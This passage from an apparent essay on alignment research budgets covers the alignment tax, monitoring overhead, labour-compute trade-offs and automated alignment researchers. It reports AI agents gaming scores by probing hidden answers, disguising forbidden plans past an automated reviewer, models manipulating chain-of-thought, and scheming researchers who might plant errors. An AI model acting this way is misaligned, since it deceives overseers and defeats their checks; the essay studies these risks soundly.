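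This overhead is 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work. Monitoring would therefore use 20 units out of 120, or a sixth, of a cluster that did only monitored work, and a smaller share if the cluster also did other work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates the overhead by describing it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

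The monitoring figure is also separate from OpenAI's 20% pledge of 2023, which was for alignment research. Monitoring is an ongoing overhead of using models that may misbehave. It can catch a model doing something dangerous, but it doesn't make the model less inclined to do it. A company could devote the full 20% to monitoring without learning how to align its next model.

Besides using compute, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Leike counted this kind of delay as a tax.

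### Does safety pay for itself?

Some people think the alignment tax is usually negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment has made virtually all leading models more capable, and gives the example of GPT-4, which is far more useful than the raw pretrained model behind it. If that were true of alignment in general, competition would encourage companies to align their models without anyone having to persuade them.

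InstructGPT is strong evidence for part of this claim. With a small amount of extra compute, OpenAI produced a model that people preferred to one more than 100 times its size. But they preferred it because it did what they asked, and it usually did so even when the request was harmful. When researchers told it to be toxic, its answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training that made it popular also made it more useful to people with bad intentions, and many of the drawbacks found in later studies come from teaching models to refuse such people.

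A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that the post treats whole techniques as having a negative tax. The post's defenders agreed that this might be too simple, since a slight change in how a developer applies a technique could produce a misaligned model. For example, RLHF that rewards flattering answers costs about as much as RLHF that rewards honest ones, and users may well prefer the flattery.

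Safety work can also pay for itself, because a developer earns nothing from a model it considers too unsafe to run. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests and improve the model's alignment.

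Monitoring is harder to justify on commercial grounds alone. It doesn't improve the answers customers get, so it pays off only if it prevents incidents that would have cost the company more than the monitoring does. That gives a company some reason to monitor, but others can bear part of the harm from an incident, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into it.

The commercial case for preventing alignment failures is weakest for the ones that worry alignment researchers most. Customers can tell whether a model follows instructions or refuses reasonable ones, but not whether it is honest or only behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise, so they have little reason to pay more for that kind of honesty. Research can lower its cost, but a company that pays even a modest alignment tax is still at a disadvantage against one that pays nothing. Leike believed in 2022 that companies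 in a highly competitive market can't afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them.

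## Would more people or more compute help most?

An alignment team with a bigger budget can hire people or buy chip-hours, and neither is much use without the other. Economists who study AI progress treat labour and compute as the two inputs to research. They have little evidence on how well one can replace the other, and it covers AI research in general rather than alignment in particular. That evidence suggests that doubling researchers without adding compute helps roughly half as much as doubling both.

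### One formula and a ceiling

The usual formula gives each input a weight, which sets how much it matters, and adds an "elasticity of substitution", σ, which sets how easily one input can stand in for the other. If labour and compute are multiples of today's amounts and have equal weights, then

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

This is a kind of average. When the elasticity is very high, it is close to the ordinary average, so plenty of one input makes up for a lack of the other. When the elasticity is near zero, output depends only on the scarcer input, as when a factory builds bicycles from frames and pairs of wheels. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute.

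Suppose a team gets ten times the labour and no more compute. With an elasticity of 1, its output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the output is

1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8

Hiring more people shrinks only the first term in the brackets. The second stays at ½, so hiring can never more than double the team's output.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times | Ceiling |
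|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

The elasticity makes little difference to the value of doubling the number of researchers, unless it is close to zero. Twice as many researchers with the same compute produce 33% to 47% more, or about half a doubling of output. If aligning superintelligence takes between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, that adds 3 or 4 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 7.5 for a full doubling of output. The elasticity matters much more for a hundredfold increase in researchers, which could plausibly come only from AIs that do research.

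With equal weights, the same figures apply to extra compute for a fixed number of people. If the elasticity is low, adding whichever input has fallen behind helps most. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 and expected compute to grow faster than the number of scientists. It noted that if compute substitutes for scientists less well than this assumes, it might be best to spend more on scientists.

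### What the data show for AI research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. In the data, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58.

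But an idea for improving a leading model may need testing on a model nearly as large, and leading models have grown enormously. So Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

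The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include operations and product staff. The first version's result also depends on the data and method used. Its elasticity drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices.

The weakest number is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was a third of training compute at every company in every year. If the true ratio is different but constant, the error wouldn't matter much, but they warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time. The one-third figure looks doubtful, since Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's other research spending in 2024 was about nine times what it spent on final training runs, though the two sources may define training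 differently.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a good reason to doubt an elasticity of zero. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought says it hasn't. Forethought estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83 to 1. With equal weights, the ceiling would then be at least 32 times today's pace.

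AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. If those guesses are close to the largest speed-up that more labour could produce, they imply an elasticity between 0.5 and about 0.8.

The weights matter too. As Kwa (2026) reports, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the speed of AI research might be roughly proportional to

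labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This assumes an elasticity of 1. Ten times the labour would make research 3.5 times as fast, and ten times the compute would make it 2.8 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute more weight. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, and in a competitive market that share should equal compute's exponent. If that exponent is two-thirds, ten times the labour would only about double the speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share in research and development across the whole economy at about 70%. With that share, ten times the labour would make research five times as fast.

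The question was still open in late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the 2025 elasticity estimates inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues admit that this is expensive. A much cheaper test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If a company asked the heads of its alignment teams, we would learn more about alignment from their answers than from any of the estimates above. Those estimates are about the search for better algorithms, where progress means needing less compute to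 reach the same capability, and alignment has no comparable measure of output.

### Which alignment work needs chips

Alignment research may need less compute than capabilities research because many of its experiments start from a model that someone else has already trained, but the amount varies enormously between projects.

Theoretical alignment research needs almost no compute. Someone trying to work out whether a superintelligence could be mathematically proven safe, as Leike hoped, needs capable colleagues and several years. A larger cluster would help little unless AI systems did some of the research.

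Interpretability and experiments on small models need moderate amounts of compute. Researchers can't always save money by shrinking the model, because some things are easier to see in larger ones. A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *A note about differential technological development* gave an example from image recognition. The features a shallow network learns from handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those a deep network learns from a large collection of photographs mostly make sense.

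The most expensive work trains a model at the frontier to find out whether an alignment method still works there. Published figures give a rough idea of the range, here at $2 per chip-hour:

| Training run | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training of a 32-billion-parameter open model, in *Safety Tax* | At most 2 | $4 |
| Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model | About 15,000 | $29,000 |
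| GPT-4o, at the low end of Epoch AI's range | 11 million | $22 million |
| GPT-4.5, midrange assumptions | 200 million | $400 million |

The first two are alignment experiments. The GPT models show what it would cost to test a method that has to be used from the start of training. A fair test would also need a comparison model trained without the method, which could double the cost.

These costs are for single runs and exclude failed attempts, smaller trials and evaluation. Across OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about a tenth of project compute. If the same was true of InstructGPT, the whole project would have cost about $290,000 at today's prices, still less than a thousandth of the cost of GPT-4.5.

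The answer depends largely on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, the compute for one such run is enough for a thousand experiments. Based on GPT-4.5's training run, each experiment would cost $400,000, less than the average grant from the UK's Alignment Project. Extrapolation is riskier in alignment than in most research on algorithms, because some dangers may appear only in models capable enough to deceive the people testing them.

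### Research that has to happen in order

In an essay, Soares argues that some alignment research takes many years no matter how many people work on it. In his simple model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, and the other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that can't be split further. With 180 people on the first part and four on the second, the work takes 25 years, and increasing the total to 10,000 people would not shorten it.

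Soares used this to criticise researchers who justify advancing capabilities by saying it helps alignment. Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer. Alignment would then arrive a year too late, even if the same work completed all 900 researcher-years that could be done in parallel.

The numbers are invented, and Soares says his real view is more complicated, but the distinction doesn't depend on the numbers. He thinks theoretical work is the most sequential, because someone may have to find the right concepts before anyone else can build on them. Studying how existing models behave is the easiest work to divide, since thousands of people can make observations at once.

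One reader objected that the essay's examples all came from mathematics and theory, while engineering is much easier to divide, citing the rapid technological progress of wartime. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but agreed that once someone had a workable framework, a huge number of engineers could help carry it out.

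The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long it will take to find a framework. Leike's 2023 plan also started with research that nobody knew how to do, followed by a long stretch of engineering, but it allowed two years for the research, compared with 25 in Soares's model. A third view in the comments, close to Leike's, is that people may not need a complete theory if each generation of AI can help align the next before developers build it.

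The rapid growth in safety papers since 2022 shows that empirical work has room for many new people. But we can tell little from it about whether they have shortened the search for a framework, if one is needed.

Experiments can be sequential too. Ho and Whitfill note that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Five experiments, each as long as GPT-4.5's training run and dependent on the result of the one before, would take between 15 months and more than two years. More chips could shorten each run, but more researchers would do little to speed it up. The 2025 proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog to audit a model, rewind its training and try again has the same limitation, because each round depends on what the last audit found.

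### The shortage of experienced leads

Even work that is easy to split up needs people who can organize it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited either by the supply of people and machines or by the means to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. In the past, it says, people and machines have usually been scarcer. A field that suddenly grew several times larger could instead lack the means to divide and coordinate its work.

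In alignment, much of that coordination falls to research leads, who decide which questions to ask and which experiments are worth running. They also save compute, since a well-designed small experiment can replace a careless large one. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, a company would need 36 times as many median researchers for the same gain. Eight guesses about capabilities research are weak evidence, but they suggest that how good researchers are can matter more than how many there are.

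Fast growth makes experienced people scarcer. If a field grows by 21% a year, at most 39% of its members can have been in it for five years. At 40% a year, at most 19% can, so each has more than four newer colleagues to guide. But alignment can recruit experienced people from other parts of machine learning, and many of the university researchers who have moved into safety already know how to run a project. They may still need time to learn which alignment problems are worth solving.

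There is no good count of how many people could lead an alignment project today. The Alignment Project had far more applicants than it could fund, but that doesn't show how many of the rejected teams had someone capable of leading them.

Adding research leads may not speed up any single line of research, because each new lead may start their own. Four times as many leads would then give the field four times as many chances to find an approach that works.

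### Inside and outside the companies

With an elasticity of 1, the value of an extra dollar spent on either input is proportional to

exponent ÷ current spending on that input

Anthropic's safety work may use roughly $700 million of compute a year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170 full-time safety staff, by the larger of the two counts. If all 170 worked at Anthropic and cost $1 million each a year, another dollar spent on people would add about five times as much research as another dollar spent on compute under Greenblatt's rule, and about twice as much with Ho and Whitfill's weights.

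This calculation is rough because the staff count and the compute figure are both uncertain and the exponents describe capabilities research. Hiring loses its advantage if the staff count is about 860 under Greenblatt's rule or 350 under Ho and Whitfill's, and Anthropic's count could be that high if it included engineers and part-time contributors. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic can find more people as good as the ones it has. OpenAI reportedly refused its Superalignment team's requests for compute, so that team may have needed compute more than additional staff.

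Outside the companies, extra compute would probably help more than extra people. The average Alignment Project grant is £450,000, or about $600,000. A team that spends $450,000 of that on people and $150,000 on compute gets 75,000 chip-hours, enough for five runs the size of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Under Greenblatt's rule, another dollar spent on compute would then add about two and a half times as much as another dollar spent on people. At a company with Anthropic's estimated budget and 170 safety staff, each person would have about $4 million of compute a year, nearly seven times the team's entire grant.

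That comparison exaggerates how much many outside teams would gain from extra chips, because they have chosen work that doesn't need them. Researchers who surveyed academics about computing told AIhub that those with little compute had settled into subfields and projects that needed less of it, so they worried about it less than policymakers expected. These academics were still very interested in the proposed National AI Research Resource, a shared American facility for academics. Their lower level of worry doesn't show that compute is plentiful, since the people who most wanted to run large experiments may have moved to a company or changed subject.

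Outside researchers also need access to models, which money can't always buy. Someone who can only send prompts to a model through a paid service can test its behaviour, but can't inspect its internal activity or change how the company trained it. Researchers can do both with open models, which anyone can download, and much academic work on the alignment tax uses them. But results from a 32-billion-parameter open model may not carry over to the systems that worry alignment researchers most. As Ho and Whitfill note, testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. Everyone else needs one of those organisations to run the experiment for them or give them access.

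## Can automated researchers supply the effort?

OpenAI's 2023 plan for aligning superintelligence was to build AI systems that would do most of the research. AI agents can now find alignment methods that beat the ideas of experienced researchers, at least on small models and on problems where a computer can score the result. Nobody has shown that agents can do the parts of alignment research that people struggle to check. The same kind of agent is also speeding up capabilities research.

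### The plan behind the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) started from a weakness of RLHF, which is that people won't be able to reliably judge the answers of a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI's researchers divided the job of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher into three steps:

1. Train the researcher. People find much alignment research hard to judge, so other AI systems would help them judge it, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model that learned from checkable tasks behaves on uncheckable ones.
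2. Validate it. Automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst of them.

OpenAI would then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work and align more and more capable systems.

This plan makes compute the main input. A company can't copy a human researcher, but it can run as many copies of an automated one as its chips allow, so compute pays for the researchers as well as their experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, ten times the compute makes a fixed group of people only 2.8 times as fast. If the labour also runs on chips, the same increase buys ten times as much of both, and research becomes ten times as fast:

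10^0.55 × 10^0.45 = 10

In 2023 there was no automated researcher to copy. The compute OpenAI promised could at first only support the people trying to build one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that building a safe human-level AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher. Automating alignment research might work even if people could never align a superintelligence by themselves.

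The argument assumes that AI will spend some time at a useful intermediate level. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubted this, because people built AlphaZero, which is superhuman at board games, without help from a human-level AI researcher. The commenter's main guess was that people would build a general superintelligence the same way. In that case, an automated alignment researcher might not exist until it was too late to use one. Carlsmith called this plausible. AI companies' heavy use of agents since then makes the gradual route look more likely, but doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

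### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on the training step. They couldn't test how well people supervise a superintelligence, so they had a weak model supervise a stronger one.

The weak model labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. Researchers train the strong model on those flawed labels, then compare it with a copy that learned from correct labels. They measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

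gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one. Higher scores are possible because the strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and even flawed labels may be enough to show it which task to do.

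Researchers need the correct answers to calculate this score. They have those answers in these experiments because people can do the tasks, but nobody would have them for a superintelligence's work. A high score therefore shows only that a method works where people can check it, and they would have to trust it everywhere else. A small model's mistakes may also be quite unlike the ones people make when they judge something too difficult for them.

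### Nine copies of Claude

In 2026, a team at Anthropic that included Leike gave the same kind of problem to AI agents (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The team ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The agents came up with ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared findings on a forum. A server sent them a score showing how much of the gap each idea recovered. The student model had 4 billion parameters, the teacher had 0.5 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

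| | People | Claude agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 9 |
| Time | 7 days | 5 days (800 agent-hours in total) |
| Best score | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the cost of training models. If the two people worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800. On that estimate, the agents got a far better result for a similar amount of money.

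The comparison favours the agents, because the two people spent their week tuning four existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, which let them fit their methods to the test.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried the methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at judging code. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The method had previously scored 0.78, but here it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

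The team suspects that its method of eliciting Sonnet's own judgements was too crude, and it tried only one idea at that scale. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. This experiment gives no evidence that the agents' methods help with a frontier model.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The team disqualified the entries it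 caught, but it may have missed some.

The agents worked much better when each started in a different direction. Otherwise, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human baseline. A thousand copies of one model may therefore explore far fewer ideas than a thousand people would, though Anthropic thinks many cheap experiments might make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising.

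### Repairing known failures

A larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents problems closer to everyday alignment work. It covered ten common failures, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator rejected any that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

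The study scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result it closed. If a model started at 50% on a test and reached 80%, the method had closed 60% of the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the study combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if there is no improvement on any one of the tests.

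The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For deception it was 82%. In all ten cases, the best method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, a better result than in the April study, but the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

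Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because they saw their results and tried again about 150 times per failure, while the people couldn't revise their ideas. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose the tests and refine the best methods, and leave most of the searching to agents.

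The experiment closest to OpenAI's 2023 plan used a model to help align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of data. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audits covered only ten failures, and Sonnet had been working to raise the score on them, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally well aligned overall.

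The monitors caught cheating in only 39 of the study's 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined one might escape it.

Anthropic may spend roughly $700 million a year on safety compute. At $22 an hour, that would buy 32 million agent-hours, about as many hours as 16,000 people work in a year. The whole field has perhaps 750 technical researchers. If an agent-hour were worth as much as a researcher's hour, a year of this spending would raise the total from 10,000 researcher-years to 26,000. If we use the illustrative range of 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years for the effort alignment requires, that would add about 10 percentage points to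 the chance of solving it. If an agent-hour is worth only a tenth as much on the problems that matter most, it would add 1.6 points.

### What agents do inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for its whole research organisation, which mostly does capabilities work. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The 3.1 figure measures running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful, so it does not establish the more than three days of research output that Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

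Agents still need a lot of help. Of the tasks they completed successfully that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. Use also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

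OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In 2023 Leike expected his team to have mostly finished building an automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. OpenAI may define the two systems differently, but its new target is nearly two years later than Leike's. It is also later than the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem.

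The best outside evidence on how much agents speed up research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, they estimate that the company's models have improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change.

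Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers used models mainly as assistants, and METR found only early signs of important work that AI did entirely by itself. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

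The doubling surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said publishing it could show competitors how to go faster. The index also measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much faster the models are improving in general.

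### Capabilities research gets faster too

METR's finding is about capabilities research, and there is no comparable estimate for alignment research. If AI speeds up both equally, the ratio of alignment to capabilities effort stays the same. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, the ratio halves, which in the illustrative model lowers the chance of solving alignment in time by 7.5 percentage points.

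There are reasons to expect a similar speed-up in alignment research and other AI R&D. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that much alignment work consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and debugging code, so agents that are good at one should be useful for the other. Many alignment experiments also need less compute. Carlsmith warns, however, that this advantage could disappear if ordinary pretraining produces misaligned models and researchers have to experiment with pretraining itself.

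But alignment may have a larger share of work that AI can't speed up. Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The overall speed-up is then

1 ÷ (uncheckable share + checkable share ÷ 10)

If 90% of capabilities research is checkable but only 60% of alignment research is, capabilities research becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research 2.2 times. The ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress then falls by more than half. A company that had given alignment 6% of its research effort would need to give it about 13% to restore the original ratio.

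The shares in this example are invented, but Chen and colleagues expect a gap for a related reason. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Some dangerous failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, so experiments on them would take far longer, while capabilities researchers would still get quick feedback. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thought the gap might be permanent, because companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue and can usually recover from a failed attempt, whereas people must assess alignment with fallible judgement and may not get another try. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, and thought this made slowing it down more important.

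A company can compensate by giving alignment more of its AI labour. In Anthropic's sample week in July, safety work used about 12% of the compute for research that AI did itself, compared with 6% of all AI research compute. If AI did all of Anthropic's research and safety kept the 12% share, the ratio of safety to other research would roughly double. That would almost make up for the gap in the example above, but one week at one company is little evidence that the share would last.

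A company that restricts some of its capabilities work doesn't necessarily move the compute to alignment. In the week after OpenAI tightened its security rules for Astra in August, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the added work was alignment research.

### Work that nobody can score

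Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up, like the share of the gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiments. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because researchers have to interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments. The hardest kind is what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think about an answer and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting. In alignment, it includes deciding which threats to worry about and whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe.

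He is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because science has a good record of telling strong work from weak. He would then use large amounts of automated empirical research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could give an AI a physics problem whose published solution it has never seen, and test which methods let non-specialists get the right answer from it. Or they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people spot errors they would otherwise miss.

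The strongest reply comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

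Bowkis and colleagues worry most about how people combine many results into one judgement. Suppose a company has five tests, each of which would miss a misaligned model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five tests depend on the same false assumption, such as that the model can't recognise a test, which would make them all miss the model. The chance of missing it is then about 5%, more than 150 times as high as before, even though each test may have worked exactly as its designers reported. Research by many copies of one model is especially likely to share assumptions because the copies have the same training. As a small example, Anthropic's nine agents settled on similar ideas.

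Human researchers also share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that people could do the work safely without AI. Later experiments expose the resulting mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model.

Chen and colleagues answer that their study avoids much of this problem because it uses tests to judge whether a method works, so no reviewer has to be persuaded. That is a good defence of the study, but somebody still has to decide whether the tests measure the right thing. The results give each side some support. When agents worked to improve their score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, but it did when they had several different tests.

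Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually let researchers train agents to do work that has no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of generalisation one of the two leading options, along with scalable oversight. This is difficult because researchers would have to predict how an agent will behave on tasks they can't grade.

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a practical example of the difficulty. If you ask an AI whether a research paper is missing an important idea, you can usually check an idea it names, but you can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that capabilities researchers have the same problem when they ask an AI for a better model design, so AI companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But failure is more dangerous in safety research, because a company that misses a flaw in its safety evidence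 may release a system it can't control, while one that misses a better design only has a less efficient model. Carlsmith makes much the same point in his essay.

### If the researcher is misaligned

The problem is worse if the automated researcher is scheming, which means secretly working towards its own goals. It could hold back good ideas or plant errors designed to escape notice. A reviewer who is good at catching honest mistakes may still miss deliberate ones.

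Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first AIs that can do the research might not be schemers, and in 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were. If they are schemers, people might detect and correct the scheming. As a last resort, people could use a possible schemer only for work they can check very thoroughly, and keep it away from anything it could use to escape or cause harm. He finds this last option frightening, and would want to use the resulting research to stop depending on such a system as soon as possible.

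Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought to detect scheming, but this method is becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that advanced models such as Astra can manipulate this reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. This matters most for the research that is hardest to check, because when people can't judge research directly, they have to rely more on knowing how and why the AI produced it.

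Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI. He also says no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. These two positions are compatible only if companies use the time gained by slowing down to make their automated researchers trustworthy, and then give them enough alignment work.

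Carlsmith still thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. But he warns that a company could have a safe and capable automated researcher and fail anyway because it gave it too little compute or time.

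## What did OpenAI promise in July 2023?

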